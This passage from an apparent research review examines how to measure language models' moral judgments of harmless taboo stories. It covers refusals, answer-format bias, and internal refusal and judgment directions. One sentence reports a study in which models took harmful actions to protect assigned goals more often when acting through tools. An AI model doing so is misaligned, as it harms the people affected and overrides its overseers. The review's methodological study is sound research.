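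The answers show that people can be bothered by an act without condemning it. The table compares two groups of 30 adults in Philadelphia, one recruited on the University of Pennsylvania campus and the other outside a McDonald's in a poor neighborhood nearby. Each figure is a share averaged across five offensive but supposedly harmless stories, including those about the dog and the siblings.

| Answer | University group | Neighborhood group |
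|---|---|---|
| It would bother me to see it | 65% | 73% |
| It is at least a little wrong | 40% | 85% |
| The person should be stopped or punished | 19% | 63% |
| A country with this custom has a bad custom | 14% | 63% |

The groups were almost equally bothered, yet the neighborhood group called the acts wrong about twice as often. A researcher who asked only the "bother" question would have missed most of this difference. "Wrong" is also a loose measure, since the university group would have punished fewer than half of the acts it called wrong. In the groups that moralized the stories, though, being bothered predicted moral judgment better than perceived harm did. In *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, answers to a "botherness" question similarly predicted models' wrongness judgments.

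The "bother" question asks about witnessing the act, and the people who answered it were already discussing the act with an interviewer. It therefore does not measure reluctance to talk. If a test of models adds a question about discomfort with the subject, that study has no human baseline for it.

Asking a model whether it finds a topic uncomfortable to discuss also produces the least trustworthy answer. A person who reports discomfort has at least some access to the feeling. A model that writes that it finds incest uncomfortable to discuss may be repeating what people write about incest, and one that writes that it has no feelings may be repeating a disclaimer from its training. Neither reply helps the researcher much in predicting how the model will respond to the next story. A model also has no information about a separate filter that will block its reply. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier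 research in which models' self-reported values failed to predict their later judgments, and self-reported discomfort may be no better a predictor.

A researcher can check whether a model's stated discomfort reflects its reluctance by comparing its discomfort ratings with its refusals for each story. If the model refuses most often on the stories it rates as most uncomfortable, the ratings are some evidence of reluctance. If it rates incest as comfortable to discuss but refuses 60 times in 100, the refusals are the better measure. The disgust question helps test whether a verdict of "wrong" is just a stock reaction to anything repugnant. A model that labels eating the dog disgusting but not wrong evidently distinguishes disgust from wrongness, so its verdict that sex between the siblings is wrong is less likely to be such a reaction.

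### Scales, fixed options and first tokens

The answer format can hide reluctance or produce what looks like a verdict. On a graded scale, a reluctant model can easily choose the neutral midpoint. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 2 frequently defaulted to a neutral answer when asked whether a character had intended a harm. The researchers interpreted this as a refusal to respond. A 4 on a seven-point scale could reflect indecision about the siblings, a judgment that the act is neither right nor wrong, or reluctance to answer. Averaging the ratings treats all three as moderate condemnation.

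A forced choice removes the midpoint, so a reluctant model can express its reluctance only through one of the two answers. One prompt in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) allows only "A" or "B" and forbids opening with a disclaimer or "I cannot". Such instructions produce tidy data, but "wrong" is probably the safer answer to a taboo story, so a forced condemnation may really be a refusal. The crossed design can detect some of these cases. If the model also picks "wrong" for the unrelated couple when the wording is explicit, its verdicts partly reflect a reaction to the words.

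A test can give models a way to avoid choosing between two actions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas with four options: the first action, the second action, "equal" and "depends". It excluded the last two when ranking the models' preferences and reported separately how often the models chose them. For a taboo story, the researcher could add a fifth option, "I would rather not answer". The test would then record some refusals as answer choices, with no need for an LLM judge to identify them. However, a model may still decline in writing, and the extra option may lead some models to decline when they would otherwise have answered.

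In principle, the probability that a model's first token opens a refusal could measure reluctance, and the relative probabilities of "wrong" and "OK" as the first token could measure judgment. But the first token is often ambiguous, because "I" can begin either "I can't discuss this" or "I think it was wrong".

The prompt also affects how much probability the verdict words receive. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) gives a small Llama model an unfinished sentence, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is", and compares the probabilities of 14 approving and 14 disapproving words. Evaluative words of this kind received 2 to 16 percent of the probability when the sentence appeared alone, and 31 to 63 percent when two fixed sentences came before it. Most of the remaining probability presumably went to ordinary continuations rather than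 refusals, so a low total for evaluative words does not prove reluctance.

Wasson and colleagues told five models to reply with only a number when comparing two Moral Foundations Vignettes. In every model, the labels "1" and "2" together received at least 98 percent of the probability on average, so the averages showed little reluctance, even though some pairs included the corpse scenario or other sexual acts. But the choices often depended on the order of the two scenarios. The researchers grouped the scenarios into six sets by severity, which gave 30 rankings of moral values across the five models. In 26 of the 30, reversing the order changed the ranking or whether the choices formed one at all. The method also measures the answer before the model does any reasoning, and the study left out Claude because Anthropic does not provide the probabilities.

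### Huang's test battery

If reversing two options can change a verdict, a researcher needs to know how much of a condemnation rate comes from the format. The most thorough attempt to measure this is Huang's study. In its 1.35 million trials, ten models in 23 configurations responded to twenty moral dilemmas, none about a sexual taboo. Each dilemma offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping it. The main analysis excludes the two veterinary dilemmas.

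The basic tool is the flip pair, two questions that pose the same decision but reverse one feature of the answer. One question might ask "Do you APPROVE" of a course of action and the other "Do you OPPOSE" it, with everything else identical. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the course when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p₋ the probability that it endorses the course when "no" is. Huang then calculates

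z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

where z estimates the model's stance and b estimates the pull of the answer format. A model that always endorses the course has p₊ and p₋ both equal to 1, so z is 1 and b is 0. A model that says "no" to everything has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1. Its z is 0, meaning no detectable stance, and its b is −1, the largest possible pull toward "no".

The same formulas work for Julie and Mark if condemnation replaces endorsement. The two questions could be "Was it wrong?" and "Was it OK?" Suppose a model answers "no" to each question 90 percent of the time. It then condemns the siblings in 10 percent of replies to the first question and 90 percent of replies to the second, so z is 0 and b is −0.8. A researcher who asked only the second, traditional question would report a 90 percent condemnation rate for a model with no consistent view.

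Pulls of this size occur in practice. The table shows three configurations, all run without reasoning. Huang flags the figures for the two Claude models because some of their answers were unusable.

| Model | Total yes-no gap (b) | Due to the word | Due to its position | Pull toward the affirmative answer, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
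| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Huang also reversed the order in which the prompt listed "yes" and "no", to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. The average of the two gaps gives the word's effect, and half their difference gives the position's effect. For Sonnet 4.5, the gap was −0.91 with "yes" listed first, which implies about −0.49 with "no" first. The average is −0.70, so most of the −0.91 gap was a preference for the word "no".

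GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased in every column but the last. For that column, Huang replaced the answer words with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and varied which letter meant what and which came first. The model favored whichever letter stood for the affirmative answer. An ordinary flip can't isolate this bias, because in a yes-or-no question the word "yes" and the affirmative answer always go together. When Huang reversed the whole question instead of a single verb, however, the bias fell from 0.42 to 0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero with eighteen dilemmas.

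Format mattered most when a model was undecided. Both questions in a pair gave the same verdict when the model clearly favored one course, but different verdicts when it was near a tie. The sibling story is therefore most exposed to these effects, at least for models that are as divided on it as people are. A model that condemns the corpse story every time could pass a flip test on it even if the model leans heavily toward one word.

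Graded scales gave more consistent results than yes-or-no questions. Huang had the models rate both courses in 24 ways, varying the scale, its direction, the wording and which course they rated, then subtracted one average from the other to get a stance between −1 and 1. Stances from equivalent versions typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21, while the yes-or-no gap reached 0.91. Reasoning also helped in some cases. It brought Sonnet 4.5's gap 0.70 closer to zero. It left GPT-5.6-Luna's small gap unchanged, but that model's hidden bias toward answering yes fell by about half.

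*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) uses a similar design with stories closer to the taboo ones. It has 105 stories in several languages, 85 of them from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, and varies the form of the question, the moral term in it, the answers allowed and their order. A researcher could also vary the wording used to describe the act and count refusals separately.

### A decision in the model's own words

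Huang's last protocol has no fixed answer options. The model reads a dilemma and two possible courses of action, and the prompt tells it to state in its own words the single course it would take, without using "yes", "no" or a letter. A second model classifies the decision as the cost-benefit course, the rule-keeping course or no clear commitment, without judging the dilemma itself. Policy refusals are recorded separately. A different company's model repeats the classification as a check.

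The two judges agreed 99.3 percent of the time, but mostly on clear cases, since both found a decision in 97.5 percent of 23,035 replies. Changing the order of the judge's options altered none of 2,257 decisions, and giving the options neutral labels altered none of 1,123. The transcribed decisions also correlated with the graded ratings, typically at 0.87, so two quite different formats seem to have measured the same thing.

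Agreement was lower on the hardest cases. Huang reread 120 replies chosen as borderline, without seeing the judges' labels. Huang agreed with one judge 88 percent of the time, and with the other 78 percent, on whether a reply committed to a course of action. A taboo story would probably produce more borderline replies, since a model can discuss both sides of incest at length without deciding.

The prompt required a single course of action, which must account for some of the 99.3 percent. In *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested free-text replies without that requirement. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one condition, four models received the post with no instructions, and another model sorted their replies into four ways of assigning blame or "no verdict".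 When two people sorted 100 of these replies, chosen to include many ambiguous ones, they agreed on 66 percent. They agreed on 89 percent when deciding only whether the reply blamed the post's writer. "No verdict" appeared mainly in the condition without instructions and rarely when the prompt required a choice.

The models' verdicts also depended on the instructions. Prompts that required a verdict from the same fixed list but structured the task differently produced the same verdict only 67.6 percent of the time. Across all three conditions, including the bare post, the verdict stayed the same in 35.7 percent of cases. Chance explains only part of this, since the models' verdicts changed on 4 to 13 percent of posts when the researchers repeated the same prompt.

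Researchers who collect free-text answers must also decide how to handle refusals. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) let models answer survey questions in any form, converted the replies to the survey's scales and tabulated the refusals. It then kept only the questions that every model had answered, so that the models could be compared directly. That is reasonable for a long survey, but in a taboo study it would remove every story that even one model refused to judge, perhaps starting with the sibling story.

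### Asking what most people would think

Some researchers ask the model to predict other people's moral verdicts instead of giving its own. In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023), the prompt asks whether "a normal (American) person" would consider the behavior in a story wrong. Where the answer depends on personal preference, the prompt tells GPT-4 to work out what an average American would say and to answer definitively. This suits a benchmark that scores a model against human labels. It also lets a model trained to deny having moral views answer without claiming any.

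Asking a model what most people would say is different from asking for its own verdict. "Most people would say it was wrong" is a claim about public opinion, and it can be true whether or not the siblings, Julie and Mark, did wrong. One of Royzman's students drew the same distinction about his own "not OK". A model could correctly predict that most Americans would condemn the siblings and still answer, when asked for its own verdict, that they did nothing wrong. Reporting the prediction as the model's condemnation would be a mistake and would tend to make every model that predicts public opinion accurately look as strict as the public.

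A researcher can diagnose a refusal by sending the same story about incest twice and changing only the final line, which asks for the model's own verdict in one version and the likely majority view in the other. If the model refuses only the first, it can discuss incest but is avoiding a moral opinion of its own. If it refuses both, the subject or the wording is the more likely cause. The first result could be mistaken for a general avoidance of moral opinions, because a provider may allow factual questions about a sensitive subject and restrict opinions only on that subject. Asking for the model's opinion on an ordinary dispute, such as a broken promise, would show whether its reluctance extends to other moral questions.

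### Whether a forced answer is a real verdict

Many of these designs press the model to answer. One objection is that if a model would ordinarily refuse to judge Julie and Mark, a prompt that allows only "A" or "B" produces a verdict that no user would see. The moral view the researcher reports would then be partly a result of her own instructions.

There is good evidence that pressing models for an answer changes how often they refuse. *No for Some, Yes for Others* compared prompts that insisted on an answer to different degrees. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, models tended to refuse more if the prompt did not insist. Without that pressure, the larger of two Llama 2 models refused 74 percent of the time and Gemma 2 9B refused 40 percent. Those models are old. The effect was also weaker for rating politeness and nearly absent on a logical inference task, so it depends on the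 subject as well as the instructions.

The effect of forced choice on the verdicts themselves is less clear. *GYROval* reviews research on cultural values and finds that forced choice alters models' answers, but that researchers disagree about the direction. In one spot check it describes, five of six free-text replies from GPT-4 took neither side, whereas a forced choice would have recorded a preference in all six. Models' stated choices can also fail to predict their actions. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports that models took the harmful action more often when they could act through a software tool than when they chose between two written options in the same situation.

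The objection is right that a forced verdict doesn't estimate what users will read. But users do press models for answers, and refusals don't show what the model would say under that pressure. Someone who gets "I can't discuss this" may ask again, insist on one word or move to another service that uses the same model with different instructions. Both behaviors are real, and a study can report both. For example, it might report that the model refused 60 times in 100 when the prompt left it free to, and called the act wrong 80 times in 100 when it had to choose. If the study uses the forced answers to fill in the 60 refusals, it should say so.

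Comparing forced answers with free ones can partly check whether forcing a choice changes the verdict. In the first invented table, the model freely gave a verdict in 95 of the 100 plain sibling trials, and about 75 percent of those verdicts were condemnations. If the rate is similar when the model is forced to choose on the same plain story, forcing probably has little effect on its judgment of the siblings. If the rate rises to 98 percent, the extra condemnations come from the format, and the forced answers to the explicit version, which drew few free verdicts, deserve even less trust.

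## Whether refusal and moral judgment are separate inside a model

Comparing a model's replies across stories and wordings gives only indirect evidence of what drives its refusals. With an open-weight model, researchers can also measure its internal state just before it replies. Counting a refusal as a condemnation would be easier to defend if a single internal signal produced both, but if the signals are separate, a refusal is weak evidence of a moral verdict.

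### How researchers read a direction

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the list has 4,096 numbers, so each activation is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

To find a refusal direction, researchers average a model's activations over prompts it refuses and subtract the average over prompts it answers. They find a judgment direction in the same way, by comparing activations just before approving and disapproving verdicts. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. If this changes the replies, the direction affects behavior and isn't merely correlated with it.

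The cosine between two directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to 0. But activations at some points in the prompt vary along only a dozen or so dimensions, where the cosine between random directions can reach 0.4. Researchers therefore have to compare a cosine with a null level, a value that the cosine between random directions rarely exceeds.

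### Harmfulness and refusal

The idea that models represent harm and refusal separately comes largely from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers read activations at the last token of the user's request and again a few tokens later, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. Activations clustered by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and by whether the model refused it at the second. At the first position, harmless requests that the model refused lay closer to other harmless requests than to harmful ones. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

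Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two had different roles. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Models normally answer "No" for a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally did not.

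A reader of the researchers' online post about *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. The researchers agreed that their refusal direction may mainly encode the words models use to refuse, and that it is an open question whether models represent the idea of declining to answer at all. This could matter for taboo stories, because a model asked whether what Julie and Mark did was OK also condemns them by answering "No". A signal that makes refusal words more likely might raise the condemnation rate without any change in moral judgment. Also asking "Was it wrong?", as Huang's flip pairs do, would help detect this.

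Later studies mostly support the separation, but only in parts of the model. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B are closely aligned around the twelfth layer and diverge in the late layers, so a cosine from one layer can't describe the whole model. They report a similar structure in five model families.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart in the models' activations before post-training, and post-training didn't systematically improve this. But in all 18 models, it increased how strongly harmful requests, compared with harmless ones, pushed the model toward refusal words.

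The reason a model gives for refusing can change while the refusal stays. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) asked Gemma 2 9B about its own instructions, which it normally declines to reveal. When they steered it along a direction taken from harmful requests, it still refused more than 80 percent of the time, but terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. They used only ten prompts, but the result is another reason not to treat "this topic is harmful" in a refusal as a moral judgment of the siblings.

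### Refusal and moral judgment in four models

Harmfulness is not the same as wrongness, so these studies address the question only indirectly. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares refusal with moral judgment itself. The study covers OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It examines OLMo-3 most closely because Ai2 publishes copies of it from many stages of training.

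The moral directions in the study come from three sets of texts: short stories about right and wrong actions, fables, and everyday moral statements. In OLMo-3, these directions formed early in pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. After 1,000 steps, they had a cosine of 0.87 with their form at the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.76 with their pretrained form, and later training did not rotate them further.

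The refusal direction resembles its pretrained equivalent much less than the moral directions resemble theirs. Its cosine with the nearest equivalent in the pretrained model was 0.155, about twice the null level of 0.07. Reblitz-Richardson contrasts this with the 0.999 that the moral directions reached by the end of pretraining, but that figure leaves out their rotation during fine-tuning. The figure that accounts for the rotation, 0.76, is a fairer comparison and still much higher than 0.155. The difference suggests that OLMo-3 acquired most of its moral distinctions from pretraining text and most of its refusal signal from later training.

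The study then compares the refusal and judgment directions at the last token before the reply, where both can be measured. It sets the null level at the 95th percentile for random directions.

| Model | Cosine between refusal and judgment | Null level |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.51 |

None of the three models shows detectable alignment. The null levels are high because activations at this token vary along only about 9 to 15 dimensions. A cosine of about 0.1 is unremarkable for two unrelated directions in so few dimensions, so the low values for OLMo-3 and Llama are weaker evidence than they look for the active separation that Reblitz-Richardson infers. Qwen's result is the least secure because its cosine is close to the null level and changes with how the data are standardized. Standardization matters here because a single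 coordinate accounts for 59 percent of the variance in Qwen's activations.

### What a refusal depends on

The refusal and judgment signals can point in different directions and still depend on the same information, so Reblitz-Richardson ran a causal test on OLMo-3. The test uses pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. It copies part of the activation from one request into the model's processing of the other, then measures how much the refusal and judgment signals change. Copying only the moral directions shows how much each signal depends on moral content.

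The table gives the effect of copying 1, 3, 8 or 16 moral directions, as a percentage of the effect of copying everything.

| Moral directions copied | Effect on refusal | Effect on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

The judgment signal kept responding as the test included more moral content, while the refusal signal leveled off at about a quarter. Copying a single harm direction moved refusal by 33 percent, at least as much as all 16 moral directions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow perception of harm, while judgment depends on much broader moral content.

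The contrast between the two columns is more convincing than the claim about harm. If one harm direction accounts for a third of the effect on refusal, the other two-thirds comes from something else, which could include the topic or the wording. The refusal results are based on only 42 pairs. In a related comparison, the gap between judgment and refusal was 21 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −7 to 39. By the study's estimate, it would take about 140 pairs to determine whether the gap is real. OLMo-3 also rarely refuses requests of this kind. It declined only about 17 percent of even the most serious ones in a graded series, so the test measured a tendency inside the model more than actual refusals.

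Another experiment found a link between the two signals in OLMo-3. Suppressing the judgment direction raised the number of harmful requests the model refused from 62 to 74 out of 100. No request went from refused to answered, and suppressing random directions did not change which requests the model refused. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether moral judgment feeds into the decision to refuse or the suppressed direction lies near the refusal mechanism.

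### The exception in Llama

In Llama, by contrast, copying the moral directions at the twelfth layer produced 85 percent of the full effect on refusal and 79 percent of the full effect on judgment. Copying the harm direction alone produced 59 percent of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals thus seem to draw on much the same moral content as its judgments, even though its cosine, the lowest of the three models, would by itself have suggested the clearest separation.

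Suppressing the refusal signal also lowered Llama's accuracy on moral questions from 75 to 60 percent, while accuracy in OLMo-3 and Qwen stayed within the range expected from random changes. If Llama refused to judge Julie and Mark, its refusal might therefore reflect some moral information, but it wouldn't be a verdict, because reflecting that information is compatible with either answer.

Qwen's result falls in between. Copying the moral directions produced 54 percent of the effect on refusal, compared with 38 percent for harm alone, but 19 pairs were too few to determine whether refusal drew on less moral content than judgment did. The evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational. While the model reasoned, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with the rest of the moral content. Causal evidence therefore supports a narrow refusal signal in only one model and counts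 against it in another.

### When a model refuses a harmless request

Asking about the ethics of Julie and Mark's night is a harmless request, so refusing to answer is more like other over-refusals than like refusing to help with embezzlement. Studies seem to disagree about whether models represent refused harmless requests as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that the model represented them as harmless. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that their activations overlapped with those of malicious requests. Weng and colleagues found a stronger harm signal in refused harmless requests than in harmless requests that the model answered, though on a standard set of such requests the signal was weaker than in harmful ones.

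Much of the disagreement may come from what each study compared. A request can lie closer to the harmless group than to the harmful one and still look more harmful than a typical harmless request. The studies also used different layers and tokens, and both choices affect the result.

A model can also learn to refuse in response to harmless parts of the harmful requests it saw in training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes such cues, including harmless events and phrases that ask for help. Refusals became less common as the researchers reworded the cues to resemble the training requests less. In the sibling story, the brother and sister being alone in a cabin could be such a cue.

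### Whether moral badness mixes with other kinds

An opposite worry is that models may represent badness only vaguely, so that "wrong" is just one of several labels they attach to anything unpleasant. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether models confuse moral value with grammatical and economic value.

In one study, researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, then made versions with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but many open models' ratings were more strongly correlated, including those of Qwen2.5 7B (0.46) and Gemma 3 27B (0.40). The closed models tested did not show this effect. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.8 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.3 to one about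 paying for clean water.

In other versions, models rated the economic value of an object in the background, such as a watch. Some closed models were affected here too. Price ratings correlated with moral ratings at 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B, whose price ratings correlated with actual prices at only 0.24.

Moral content interfered with ratings of grammar and price more than the reverse. Moral ratings from Qwen2.5 7B correlated at 0.97 with human moral ratings and only 0.05 with human grammar ratings. When Cho and colleagues suppressed the moral direction, ratings of grammar and price became more accurate.

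For the sibling story, this is mildly reassuring about answers to "Was it wrong?" but raises a concern about other questions a researcher might ask. If a model's moral view can lower its rating of a sentence's grammar, it could also raise its rating of how disgusting an act is or how uncomfortable a topic is to discuss. High ratings for wrongness, disgust and discomfort might then all reflect a single moral judgment. But the study didn't test disgust, which is harder to separate from morality than grammar is. People's own ratings of disgust and wrongness were closely correlated for the story about the cousins, so a strong correlation in a model wouldn't by itself show that the model confuses the two.

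### From harmful requests to taboo stories

Nearly all this evidence about refusal comes from requests for help with something harmful, not from questions about whether an act was wrong. None of Reblitz-Richardson's example prompts is sexual. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace studied seven categories of harm in OLMo-3, including violence, privacy violations and hate speech, but none of the seven was sexual. The directions for these categories stayed partly different throughout training, so a sexual category might well have its own direction. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) reports only that internal features linked to sexual content often occur together with refusal.

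Refusals also differ by type. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measured directions for eleven kinds of refusal and similar behavior, including refusals of inappropriate topics, and found that the cosine similarities between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6. But steering along any of them raised refusal rates in much the same way. A refusal to discuss incest might therefore have its own direction and still work through the same general mechanism as other refusals.

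Reblitz-Richardson's study is also limited to four models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and outsiders can't read the activations of the largest commercial models. Activations also wouldn't explain a block by a content filter.

To test whether the result holds for taboo stories, a researcher could repeat the copying test with them on open models that refuse some of them. She would need many wordings of each story, not just many trials of one wording, because the activation before the reply depends only on the prompt and is the same whether the model then refuses or answers. She could build the refusal direction from wordings the model refuses and wordings it answers, and the judgment direction from verdicts on ordinary moral questions, half of them phrased so that "yes" means condemnation.

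A researcher would also need a direction for sanctity inside the model. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, built one for each of 14 models by comparing sanctity scenarios with the others in an expanded set of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. They found that the foundations have distinguishable directions and that steering a model along them shifts its moral answers. But some of the sanctity scenarios are sexual, so the researcher would have to remove those or the direction might partly represent sexual content.

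The main test would be to copy only the sanctity part of the activation from the sibling story into the story about an unrelated couple. If the judgment signal moved toward condemnation and the refusal signal did not change, the two would be separate for this taboo. If both moved, refusal would depend partly on the moral content, as it seems to in Llama. A second test could copy the part that distinguishes explicit from plain wording. If the model is reacting only to the words, this should change refusal but not judgment.

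The wordings would have to match closely in other respects. Maruyama and Pace found that their directions separated harmful from harmless prompts well even in a copy of OLMo-3 that had barely begun training, so the directions must have picked up differences in vocabulary and format. A sensible minimum would be about 140 pairs, the number Reblitz-Richardson's study estimates for its own comparison.

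The same experiment could give a rough estimate of m, the share of missing verdicts that would have been condemnations. If the judgment direction predicted the model's verdicts on the wordings it answered, the researcher could use that direction to predict the missing verdicts. She would have to assume that the direction works the same way on refused wordings, which she can't check unless the model eventually gives a verdict on some of them.

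## What studies of models on taboo stories have found

Testing a model on taboo stories takes only a story, a question and a way to record the answer, so researchers don't need access to the model's activations. Most have used stories that psychologists had already tested on people. One early system condemned nearly everything it was shown. Later models have judged about as severely as people do, or somewhat less severely. Most of the researchers did not report refusals, so it is hard to tell how refusals affected these results.

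### Delphi, which always answered

The Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online in October 2021, after training it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations. A user typed in a situation, and Delphi returned a label (1 for good, −1 for bad, 0 for neutral) and a short phrase such as "It's ok". Delphi had no label for declining to answer, so refusals could not distort the share of situations it judged bad.

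Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi the five stories from the interviews by Haidt, Koller and Dias, including those about a family that eats its dog and siblings who kiss. They had already given Delphi several morality questionnaires, and its answers favored personal autonomy, care and fairness. People with that outlook are unlikely to condemn the acts in the stories, so the researchers expected Delphi to find them acceptable, but it classified the acts in all five as wrong.

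Delphi may have labeled anything unusual as wrong. Fraser and colleagues also tested it on 16 scenarios about odd but innocent behavior, such as a man putting ketchup all over his Caesar salad. People had rated these 0.2 on average on the scale from 0 to 4, but Delphi labeled 11 of them wrong and none neutral. At that rate, a system that had learned nothing about taboos would still label five odd acts in a row wrong about 15 percent of the time, so five condemnations out of five are weak evidence of a purity norm.

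Delphi did use the neutral label in some cases. It called it wrong to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb, and labeled not torturing the person neutral, but it never used that label for ketchup. Having an answer to every question rules out one kind of error, but it doesn't make each answer a considered verdict.

### Sanctity ratings compared with people's

Most later studies use the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which let researchers compare a model's ratings with the human panel's on the same scale. Kirgis had 21 models rate 116 of the scenarios from 0 to 4. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people had, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was widest for loyalty. Among models from the same company, the larger and more capable ones tended to be further from the human ratings, mainly because they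 put less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty.

Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, gave 90 of the scenarios to six chatbots through their public websites, in five rounds. For sanctity violations, the average rating was 2.92 from DeepSeek V3, 2.74 from Mistral, 2.58 from Grok 3 and 2.36 from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The human average is 2.8, so DeepSeek was slightly harsher than people and the other three were milder, although the human figure covers the full set of scenarios.

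The researchers also measured how consistent each chatbot's ratings were across rounds. Their statistic is 1 if a chatbot never changes its rating of any story, and close to 0 if its ratings of one story vary as much as its ratings of different stories.

| Chatbot | Sanctity | Fairness | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
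| Grok 3 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Mistral | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Claude | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

In every chatbot except Gemini, ratings were more stable for sanctity than for the other five foundations. This may not reflect firm moral views about purity, because the stability statistic also rises when the stories in a group get very different ratings. Grok's and Mistral's most common sanctity rating was 4, the maximum, yet their averages were well under 3, so they must also have given many low ratings. A chatbot that gave 4 to every sexual story and 1 to every other sanctity story would look almost perfectly stable, whether it was judging the acts or reacting to the subject.

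The prompt could have encouraged such a reaction, because it told the chatbots to choose exactly one rating and justify it in one sentence, without hedging.

Oliver and colleagues used keyword rules and a statistical classifier to identify which moral foundation each chatbot's one-sentence justifications appealed to. Depending on the chatbot, only 22 to 40 percent of the justifications for sanctity stories were classified as appealing to sanctity, while justifications for care and fairness stories matched their own foundations 82 percent of the time on average. That would fit the view of Gray and colleagues that people condemn impure acts because they see harm in them. But Oliver and colleagues also report a 93 percent match for sanctity, from what seems to be the same procedure, and their explanation does not reconcile this with the lower figures.

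*MM-MoralBench* (2024) adapted moral scenarios for models that can interpret images. People rate sanctity violations as more wrong than violations of any other moral foundation, but most of the models performed worst on them. The models often classed the violations as acceptable or unrelated to morality. Refusals can also lower scores in a test that marks answers right or wrong, but a model that answers "acceptable" has given a lenient verdict rather than refused.

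*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* (2025) comes closest to the original psychology studies. It gave GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 harmless taboo stories like those used to study moral dumbfounding. The models condemned the acts slightly less than people typically do and were less inclined to say someone should prevent them. The models' reports of how much an act would bother them predicted their wrongness judgments, but perceived harm did not. The abstract gives only the direction of these results, without condemnation rates or a count of refusals in the judgment task.

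All four studies suggest that recent models' verdicts are, if anything, mild. But Kirgis, Oliver and *MM-MoralBench* all rely on the same human ratings, from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, so if those raters were unusually severe, the models would look mild in all three. The dead dog study uses another kind of story, so its agreement is stronger evidence.

### What happened to the missing ratings

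Kirgis's paper does not mention refusals. Its printed formula, which in effect scores a refusal as 0, applies to seven of the 21 models (five from OpenAI and two from xAI). If one of these models otherwise matched the human sanctity average of 2.8 but put a tenth of its probability on the opening words of a refusal, it would score about 2.5. The same loss would lower a loyalty score only from 2.0 to 1.8. The formula could therefore make a model look milder than people on sanctity even when its judgment was the same as theirs.

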